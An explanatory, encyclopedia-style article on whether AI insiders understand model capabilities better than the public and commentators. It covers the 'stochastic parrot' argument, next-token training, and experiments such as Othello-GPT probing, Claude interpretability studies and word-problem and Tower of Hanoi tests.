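# Public awareness of advanced AI, and the gap between AI insiders and mainstream commentators

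## The claim that insiders see something the public does not

Public awareness of advanced AI is what people outside the AI industry know about what current AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. It became widely disputed after late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and introduced the general public to a technology that mostly researchers had followed until then. People who build such systems often say that the public, and many of the writers who explain AI to the public, underrate them. Sceptics answer that the builders overrate the products they are selling.

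Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much-quoted version of the builders' claim in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI companies, had "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what was about to happen. He thought financial analysts were wrong to expect that the chipmaker Nvidia was near its peak. He accused mainstream pundits of wilful blindness for insisting that a model is "just predicting the next word", and said they allowed at most for one more change on the scale of the internet. He himself found it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work, would exist by 2027, and he expected machines smarter than any of his readers by the end of the decade.

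In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that the few hundred insiders should be believed because they had trusted the trendlines and so had correctly predicted the advances of the preceding years. He granted that it remained to be seen whether they would be right about the next few years, and his dated forecasts can now be checked. He also stated that the essays drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. On this account the insiders' edge comes less from secrets than from a readiness to extend published trends, which makes his estimate of a few hundred look odd. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had worked with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, praised the essays warmly on his blog, where a reader objected that tens of thousands of people must have reached the same conclusions from the same public data. After going through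 half of the text, the reader found it compelling but still thought the number was wrong.

The charge against pundits may also be out of date. In AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, a reviewer who had once sided with the sceptics judged that the charge had been true a year earlier but that the mood had since shifted. Executives still make similar complaints. Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* collects several, including a remark by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that it "cracks me up" to hear people call AI underwhelming.

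The journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the gap differently from Aschenbrenner in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, a column for the news site Axios. They wrote that most people find AI only modestly useful, like a better search engine, while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Their example of the first group is a mid-career manager who has little time to experiment, uses AI for searches and better emails, and does not understand the hype. Their example of the second is a data scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, who watches rapidly improving systems all day and talks about them with like-minded people at night.

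Both characters are invented, and the column gives no figures for what "most people" find, so that claim needs checking against polls. But the manager may be quite right about the tools on the office computer, and VandeHei and Allen do not accuse the manager of blindness. The insiders' fears were also public the week the column appeared. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, had just resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity, and his posts had drawn 142 million views. Evidently, millions of people can hear such a warning without learning much about what the systems do.

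### Language models and agents

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

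Developers build the model in stages. During pre-training, they run it over a very large body of text and compare its probabilities at every point with the token that actually comes next. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is zero if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Over the whole body of text, an automatic procedure repeatedly shifts the model's adjustable numbers slightly to lower the penalty. This process is popularly called "next-word prediction."

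After pre-training, a model continues documents. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in the training text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. In mathematics and programming, they can also reward correct answers regardless of what people prefer, such as code that passes its tests.

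"It only predicts the next word" fairly describes pre-training and how a trained model produces text, one token at a time. It omits post-training, where the reward depends on how good the whole answer is.

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. A program that developers call a harness gives the model operations such as searching the web, reading a file or running code. When the model outputs a request for one of these, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop can run for many rounds without a person stepping in.

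What people believe about AI may depend a good deal on which AI products they have used. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made this argument in April 2026. According to The Decoder, he contrasted people who judge AI by outdated models with people who use the latest ones inside coding harnesses for professional work, where the models could by then restructure entire codebases or hunt for security flaws on their own. He thought the two groups were talking past each other. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the post, added that people naturally assume the AI they can speak to is the smartest one, but ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024.

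### Four questions in one dispute

Arguments about the gap tend to run together four questions:

- Do the models understand anything?
- What can they do?
- How soon will they do more?
- How much will society change as a result?

Whether a model understands anything depends on what goes on inside it and on what one means by the word, while its capability is judged by what it does when tested. A person may be certain that a chess program has no idea what a game is and still rightly expect it to beat a grandmaster. Someone may likewise accept the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", a metaphor from a 2021 paper for systems that string words together by probability without reference to meaning, and also accept that a coding agent can rework a large program. In his sentence about pundits, Aschenbrenner treats a remark about how models work as a low estimate of what they will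 do. Some commentators may well have drawn that inference, but repeating the remark does not by itself deny any capability.

Izzy Grosof, commenting on Aaronson's post, doubted the models' capability. Grosof wrote that language models did as well as high-school students on high-school tests, but that this mainly showed how little of a student's ability the tests measure. Grosof predicted that the models would be useful in limited settings, such as autocomplete, but would not be very important. This forecast can be tested, and the agents that Karpathy described two years later already do much more than autocomplete.

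AI can also improve quickly without changing society much. The political writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that those who predicted very fast improvement "have clearly been correct", so he is puzzled by the lack of disruption and asks where the growth and the job losses are. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a fuller position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". Aschenbrenner described an internet-scale change as the most that blinkered pundits could imagine, but these two researchers defend something close to that view after long study of the subject. They may be mistaken, but it would be hard to say that they have not noticed AI's progress.

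Technical knowledge does not reliably help people predict social effects. Another of Aaronson's commenters, Seth Finkelstein, recalled the promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. The people who made that promise understood the physics, but this did not help them predict the economics. Aaronson drew the opposite lesson from the analogy, replying that nuclear weapons did transform world politics, much as a few people who had sounded "nutty" at the time had foreseen.

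### Insiders, experts, commentators and the public

An insider, in the strict sense, works at a company that develops the most capable models, or works closely with such models. An expert is someone a survey recruited for their knowledge of AI, which can include academics, economists and policy researchers who have never tried an unreleased system. Commentators are journalists, academics or authors who explain AI to a general audience. The public is everyone else, and in practice usually means a sample of adults in one country. A person can belong to more than one group. Aschenbrenner, for example, wrote as a commentator but had previously been an insider.

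News reports often blur the line between AI experts and AI insiders. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed people it called AI experts. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* gives the definition as people living in the United States whose work or research relates to AI and who had been authors or presenters at an AI-related conference in 2023 or 2024. Many of them may never have worked at a leading AI company. Yet the published summary of an interview about Pew's findings, recorded by the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025, refers to the optimism of "AI insiders", and Futurism's *Ordinary People Fear AI* calls a similar group of surveyed experts "giddy industry insiders". NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* uses the word more accurately, for Anthropic's own staff.

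Using the word "insiders" loosely damages the argument. Pew's experts are far more hopeful about AI than the public is, whereas the builders in the Axios column are afraid of it. These are different people answering different questions, but calling them all "insiders" makes their views seem contradictory.

### What insiders know, and what may mislead them

Insiders in the strict sense do have advantages. AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on future models months in advance. As VandeHei and Allen point out, this means they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can observe. Anthropic's employees also have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report relaying Business Insider.

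The companies also hold data on their own work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few people elsewhere have had a similar experience. However, the figures are the company's own, and hours of agent activity measure how much the agents were used, not how much of their work was worth doing.

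It is less clear how much of the difference in outlook these advantages explain. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, compared the company's staff with US adults and found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The two groups were much closer in their views of the present. *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an article on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, notes that about a quarter of each group believed a current system could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. The article concludes that privileged access cannot be the whole explanation, since it should also affect judgments of the present.

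The inference is reasonable but not certain. A quarter of the public may have only guessed what a quarter of the staff knew, and people who see successive unreleased models learn mainly how fast AI is changing, which is what the two groups disagree about. Regular use seems to matter somewhat. According to TecnoAndroid, 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never tried such tools and 96% of Anthropic's staff. But people who expect much of AI are probably also quicker to start using it.

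Insiders also have several sources of bias, and money is the most obvious. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 and that he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside his essays. The fund stood to gain if others came to share his view. Anthropic has been preparing to sell shares to the public. According to *Naše technologie je pro lidstvo existenční riziko. Společnost Anthropic míří na burzu*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz that cites Reuters, the company's prospectus describes AI as a technology that could change the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. Warnings of catastrophe can also serve as advertising, and VandeHei and Allen acknowledge that critics see them as "fear-based marketing". Money explains less when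 a researcher, like Coxon, gives up his post to issue a warning.

Self-selection can raise expectations among insiders even if they are all honest. People who expect AI to be a minor technology have little reason to join a company that is trying to build AGI, so a survey of its staff would find high expectations even if nobody had learned anything there. PC Gamer made the same point about the conference speakers Pew surveyed, comparing them to a man selling a health tonic.

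Insiders also tend to know one another. Aschenbrenner thanks a list of friends and colleagues for "formative discussions", several of them prominent researchers at the leading companies, and Aaronson, who recommended the essays, introduces him as a friend. A few hundred people who work together and spend their weekends on the same subject may well be right, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached the same view separately.

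### Evidence that bears on the claim

Theoretical arguments about next-word prediction can show what a model could or could not learn from text, if their premises hold, and experiments on models can test some of those premises. Checking the charge against commentators requires reading their articles and books, since only these show whether a writer used "autocomplete" as a description or as a reason to expect little. Polls measure what the public has heard of, uses and fears. They are a weaker measure of knowledge, because a person can fear AI without knowing much about it. Surveys that use the same questions for experts and the public measure how far apart the two groups are, but not which is closer to the truth. Psychologists can also compare people's estimates of a particular system's performance with its actual performance. The best evidence on the pace of improvement and its effects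 comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which developers score their models), records of how firms and households use AI, and dated predictions old enough to compare with what happened.

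## The argument that a next-word predictor cannot understand or reason

The remark that a language model "only predicts the next word" has an academic argument behind it that is older than ChatGPT. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, gave the fullest version in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The paper followed a long Twitter dispute in 2018 and won an award at a leading conference in the field, as the essay *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Bender and Koller objected to researchers and journalists who described models such as Google's BERT as "understanding" language. They argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way, even in principle, to learn its meaning.

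### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation *M* between form and something outside language. It consists of pairs (*e*, *i*) of an expression *e* and a communicative intent *i*, such as getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. This takes more than knowing dictionary definitions. Someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

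In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph over an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it predicts accurately how B will answer A. It has never seen any of the things they write about. One day, O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

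Small talk goes well because it requires only coherent text. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it. O cannot tell what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote in similar situations. A accepts the reply only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O cannot help. Bender and Koller wrote that solving this problem requires mapping words onto real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking.

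Bender and Koller tried the bear scene on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. One of its five answers began, "Take one stick and punch the bear, and then run faster to the store." They also had it complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They judged that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model. This prediction soon proved wrong. Two years later, *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited models that solved complex quantitative problems.

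### The stochastic parrot

The argument's famous image, the "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning".

That definition is a single sentence in a paper mostly about the harm that ever larger models might do. Bender and colleagues began with environmental damage, citing an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. They also worried about bias, because text from the internet overrepresents some groups. GPT-2's training data came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Readers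 also tend to take fluent text for something a person meant. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after machine translation turned the "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them".

Bender and colleagues said little about future capability. They expected models to keep growing as long as size correlated with better performance, and they did not predict that the improvement would stop. They did write that language models succeed only at tasks that "can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but this doesn't rule out any task until someone shows which ones cannot be approached that way. Their clearest forecast is in a footnote about automatic captions, which they thought might never be good enough to replace captions written by people. They mainly asked whether larger models were worth the costs and risks, a question that also applies to technology that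 works. Citing the parrot argument as a reason to expect little from future models therefore requires an additional premise.

### From "trained to predict words" to "cannot reason"

Written out with that extra premise, the argument runs as follows:

1. A language model's training consists entirely of predicting the next token of a text.
2. Text is pure form. It contains neither the things that the words stand for nor the intentions of the writers.
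3. A system that learns only from form learns only patterns of form.
4. Understanding language means connecting form to something outside language.
5. Therefore, a language model does not understand language.
6. Reasoning, planning and solving new problems require understanding.
7. Therefore, a language model cannot reason, plan or solve new problems.

Bender and Koller argued mainly that a next-word predictor cannot understand. To conclude from this that models cannot reason or solve problems, one must also assume that these abilities require understanding, and this is the weak premise. Bender and Koller relied on it in the bear scene, but elsewhere in the paper they were willing to give it up. They discussed translation software that had learned from separate collections of text in two languages, with nothing to connect the two. If such software became as accurate as the usual kind, they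 wrote, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding.

Whatever else a model turns out to do, a critic can give the same answer, that the task never required understanding. This makes the claim "it does not understand" very hard to refute, but it also means that people can no longer use it to predict what the next model will do.

Bender and Koller argued that a mere pattern-learner would eventually fail because people constantly find new things to say, so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But this follows only if O answers by looking up stored replies.

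### What the training objective leaves open

Nothing in the training objective obliges a model to work by looking things up. Over a text of *n* tokens, training lowers the average penalty, or loss:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of the text, *p*₂ its probability for the second, and so on. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.6 on the right token gives a loss of 0.51 nats and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11, so a text of just those two tokens has an average loss of 0.31. The formula uses only these probabilities, so a table of remembered phrases would get the same score as a working simulation of whatever the text describes if both produced the same probabilities.

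No lookup table could be large enough to predict some texts. Suppose a text consists of sums, each giving two 20-digit numbers and their total. There are about 10⁴⁰ possible pairs of such numbers, but a training text of a hundred trillion tokens has only 10¹⁴ tokens, so almost every later sum will be new to the model. If the model still gives high probability to the right digits, it must be carrying out some procedure that amounts to addition. The training objective also rewards partial progress. A model that can only guess has an average loss of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, per digit, and each digit it learns to work out lowers that average.

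Chess offers a similar case. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes a talk by the linguist Chris Potts about a model that learns from recorded sequences of moves, without being told the rules or what counts as success. Such a model would predict far better if it kept track of where the pieces stand. These examples show what a model would have to do to predict well, and that a predictor need not merely parrot its training data. Only experiments can establish whether any actual model has learned to add or to follow a game.

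The objective does have a built-in limitation, because it rewards matching the text whether or not the text is true. Suppose that seven in ten writers complete a sentence with a popular myth and three with the truth, and that nothing earlier in the text shows which kind of writer wrote it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.7 and the truth 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives the myth 0.1 and the truth 0.9 has a higher average loss, 1.64 nats. Training on prediction alone therefore pushes a model towards repeating the myth, even if its internal workings would allow it to do better.

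### Training beyond prediction

Developers now train their models on more than prediction, however. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems "trained only on the task of string prediction". They argued, for example, that a model trained on all the well-formed code in the Java programming language on the website GitHub, but never shown what a program does when it runs, could not work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to identify and interpret these tests could conceivably learn the meaning of Java. Developers deliberately supply much the same link between programs and results in post-training, when they reward a model for code that passes its tests.

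For ordinary language, the extra signal is weaker. When people compare two answers, their ratings record at best which answer served them better. Even so, Bender and Koller mentioned records of whether a dialogue succeeded as a possible source of grounding (a link between words and the world), and ratings are fairly similar to such records. They also accepted that photographs combined with text might provide grounding, and many current models train on both.

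Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that fine-tuning works in much the same way as pre-training, with more specialised data and sometimes human feedback, so that models learn to predict tokens from start to finish. This fits the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers, but it fits reinforcement learning badly, because no stored text supplies the right next token. The reward used instead is not necessarily better, since raters who cannot check an answer may well prefer the one that sounds right.

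### Whether words need the world

Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Felix Hill, an insider who worked at Google's AI company DeepMind, challenged the idea that meaning has to come from a link between words and things. They noted that "justice" has no visible referent and "perpetual motion machine" can have none at all, yet both are meaningful. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular kind of object, since one can imagine stamps made of glass or stamps larger than a house. Roughly, something is a stamp because one pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts.

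If the theory is right, a model can learn part of the meaning of "stamp" from text alone. Piantadosi and Hill argued that text carries traces of human concepts because people used those concepts to write it. A model could infer the concepts from text, much as one can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. They did not claim that models' concepts match people's. The gaps they listed include knowledge of people's goals in using words and the ability to simulate how one's own actions affect the surroundings.

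Bender and Koller had anticipated part of this reply. They accepted that the internal states of neural networks capture similarities between words, but called this a weak reflection of meaning that would not help anyone build a coconut catapult. The example may support their case less than it seems to. Advice on a catapult depends a good deal on how weight, tension and leverage relate to one another, and people write about these relations at length. Recognising a coconut is easier, and A can do that.

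Piantadosi and Hill also held that people can tell what meanings a system has only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture, training data or objective. This counts against the parrot argument and equally against enthusiasts who infer understanding from the size of the training run.

In another reply, from 2024, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen accept that words need a link to the world and argue that the training text itself provides it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell their example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She has never heard of Peano before, and the claim is false, since the proof was Gödel's. Yet when she repeats it to her teacher, she is talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who used it for him.

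The idea goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke. As *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) explains it, the word "Paris" refers to Paris because of the name's history, and examining the speaker's mind would not reveal why it does. Mandelkern and Linzen concluded that a model's training text is more than bare form, because its words come with histories of meaningful use.

Several philosophers and linguists have objected. Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) argues that a word's history does not generally determine what it refers to. Baggio and Murphy's *On the referential capacity of language models* replies from the rival, internalist tradition. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that Kripke himself required an intention to use a name as others had used it. A person who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using the name to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern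 and Linzen answer that the intention can be as slight as an intention to belong to a language community. They admit that they see no clear argument for or against a model having such an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention decides whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about the animal or the sports equipment. A model, they say, encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, in both cases, but this is true only of the first step of the computation. Later steps combine the vector with those of the surrounding tokens, so "bat" after "cave" ends up with different numbers from "bat" after "cricket". Their point still holds where the context is ambiguous, because a person would mean one or the other, and it is hard to say what in the model would determine which meaning applies.

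The dispute over whether a model's words mean or refer to anything matters little to a reader who wants to know what the models can do. Lucy refers to Peano successfully even though she is wrong about him, so a model could also have reference without competence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's words mean anything, but they call the models "highly proficient" at producing informative text and accept that readers can gain knowledge from it. One of their examples is a question about how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. On their view, a model's answer would be strictly meaningless, but a passenger could still use it to get there.

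### Shortcuts and fluent text

Critics can reply to the addition example that a model can reach a low average loss through shallow shortcuts. This is a better reply than insisting that models only store phrases. Suppose only one token in a thousand depends on a real step of reasoning, and a model gives that token a probability of 0.01 where a good reasoner would give it 0.9. This raises the average loss by only 0.0045 nats, because the loss is averaged over all thousand tokens. The sums in ordinary text are also mostly short and often repeated, so a model can do well on them without learning to add.

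Shortcuts can produce high test scores too. Bender and Koller cited a study in which BERT did very well on a test of reasoning about arguments, then fell to chance once researchers added items that made certain telltale words useless as clues. Such shortcuts explain good results on familiar material, but they are a less plausible explanation when a model correctly answers questions whose possible variations vastly outnumber the examples in its training text, as with 20-digit sums.

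The other good reply is that fluent text can mislead the people who judge the models. Bender and colleagues argued that readers of any text automatically form a picture of its writer and of what the writer wants to convey, and that this picture is a convincing illusion when a machine produced the text. Bender and Koller recalled that people grew attached to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s. The argument also applies to insiders, who read more machine-written text than almost anyone. Long hours with a fluent model may give them a better idea of its abilities, or may only strengthen their impression that it understands.

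The warning matters most for advice, conversation and prose, and least for programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can check the result. A sympathetic reader can find sense in a vague essay, just as A found it in "Cool idea, great job!", but a faulty program will fail a well-designed test however sympathetic the reader is.

### What theory can settle

Theory can settle some conditional claims. If understanding means linking words to intentions, and if text contains no trace of intentions, then a system that has only text cannot understand. If a model reliably completes long sums it has never seen, then it does more than recall them. Establishing either condition takes evidence, or at least a decision about how to use a word.

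Knowing that a system was trained to predict text is not enough to determine how well it will perform. Bender and colleagues describe the language models of the 1980s as components of systems for speech recognition and translation. Traditional models of that type usually predicted each word from the previous five or fewer. GPT-3 could produce text that seemed coherent over whole paragraphs. Bender and colleagues stress that all these systems are language models in the same sense, because developers trained them all to predict text. But that shared description cannot explain why GPT-3 could write such paragraphs when the older systems could not, and it gives no indication of what the next system will do.

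## Experiments on what language models compute and where they fail

Knowing how a language model is trained doesn't settle whether it recalls phrases or works out what a text describes, so researchers have had to examine actual models. Some search a network's internal numbers for signs that it represents the situation described in the text. Others slightly alter a familiar problem and check whether the model still answers correctly. In 2026, the best models became good enough to be tested on mathematical problems that nobody had solved, which is a harder test because there is no answer to recall.

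### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The written record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so a person has to replay the game and keep track of every disc to tell which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists without giving it a board or the rules. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that after training on championship and computer-generated games, the network suggested legal moves with high accuracy. Accuracy alone does not show how the network produces its moves.

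To find out, Li and colleagues used probes. As the network processes a game, each layer turns the moves so far into a long list of numbers, *x*. A probe is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from *x*, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the numbers in *x* for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A non-linear probe runs *x* through a small neural network first. The non-linear probes predicted the state of the squares with high accuracy, while the linear probes did poorly.

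A successful probe shows only that *x* contains the information, not that the network uses it. Because the moves determine the board, a large enough probe could in principle compute the board itself from a record of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore also intervened. They changed *x* so that the probe read a different board, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions shifted to match the altered board, even though the list of moves in the input stayed the same. A network that didn't use its internal board would have kept making the same predictions. Intervention is a stronger test than probing because it shows whether the information affects the output.

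*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Whether a disc is black then depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and no single weighted sum can combine these correctly. Linear probes worked when Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty", and they could steer the model's moves by adding to *x*. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Yuan and Søgaard concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99%.

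Othello-GPT is purely a next-token predictor, so it is the kind of system the parrot argument describes. It is also an easy case, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas an English text seldom determines everything it describes. A defender of Bender and Koller can add that the network has inferred one pattern of form from another, and that neither connects to anything outside the game. This may be right about meaning, but a defender who says it gives up the claim that a predictor can only stitch together sequences from its training data.

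### Planning and inference inside Claude

Commercial models are far larger than Othello-GPT, and nobody knows in advance what to look for in them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that respond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features affected which others as the model produced an answer.

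In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues had the model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so the model was not relying only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, leaving the input unchanged as in the Othello-GPT experiment, the model answered "Sacramento". The blogger ht0324 found this swap convincing in a review of the paper.

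Lindsey and colleagues' work on rhyme bears directly on the phrase "it only predicts the next word". Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that it had identified candidate rhyming words before it began the second line. A model that produces text one token at a time can evidently still plan several words ahead. Anthropic also reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it stores English and French phrases separately.

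These are case studies that a company carried out on its own product. They show that the model sometimes infers and plans, but not how often. Answering a two-step question about state capitals is also a modest feat.

In July 2026 the company's researchers described a tool called the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). If a small change *δ* in the model's internal numbers *x* changes its output by roughly *Jδ*, the matrix *J* (the Jacobian) records how strongly each number affects each possible output. *J* varies with the context, so the researchers average it over many contexts. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens identifies the concepts that a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize", whether or not they appear in the text.

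Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small stock of information available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing runs automatically. *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a post relaying Anthropic's summary, gives the example that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluent, grammatical text and recalled simple facts, but lost what the summary calls its "higher-order cognitive functions".

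The parrot description fits the blocked model fairly well, because it produces smooth text without much reasoning behind it. The intact model does measurably more. The experiment also supports Bender and colleagues' insistence that fluency is poor evidence of reasoning, since it shows that fluency can persist when reasoning is gone.

Independent support is still limited. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, and Anthropic's team revised the report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model. It concludes that the work demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks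 them.

### Word problems with an irrelevant clause

The best-known evidence for the parrot description comes from school arithmetic. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, into templates in which details such as the numbers could be changed while the reasoning stayed the same. A second set, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. For example, a baker sells 40 loaves in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, and five of the afternoon loaves are slightly burnt. The baker has sold 70 loaves, but a model that turns every number into an operation will subtract five.

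Popular accounts often treat the two results as one. For some of the models, changing the details left accuracy very close to the original score, while adding the irrelevant clause caused a significant drop, which was larger in the more recent models than in the older ones. The researchers also showed each model eight worked versions of the same question first, which should have made clear that the extra information did not matter. This helped some models considerably, but not all. The researchers concluded that models tend to convert statements into operations without understanding them.

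The weakness was still measurable two years later. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to write new irrelevant clauses that sounded relevant, and compared them with plain filler of matched length. The clauses lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, whether models answered directly or wrote out their reasoning. Filler that contained a number lowered it by 6.7 points when models answered directly and by 5.2 when they wrote out their reasoning. Filler without digits had no detectable effect. Evidently stray numbers misled the models, especially numbers that seemed to belong to the problem, and added length alone did not.

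The experiments behind these figures include patching, in which researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another. Outsiders can do this only with models whose internals they can access, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest closed models of 2026. A drop of ten points also leaves most answers unaffected. The drop is good evidence that models use shortcuts, but people fall for misleading details too. Without a human comparison group, it does not show that the models' arithmetic is different in kind from people's.

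### The Tower of Hanoi and the limits of long answers

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers gave equal amounts of computation to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its reasoning mode, and to DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

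The models without reasoning did better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed on hard ones, however much computation they had. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-examined two of the puzzles and reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi fell sharply beyond about eight disks, as models broke the rules and repeated earlier positions. The models also wrote less as the puzzles became too hard for them.

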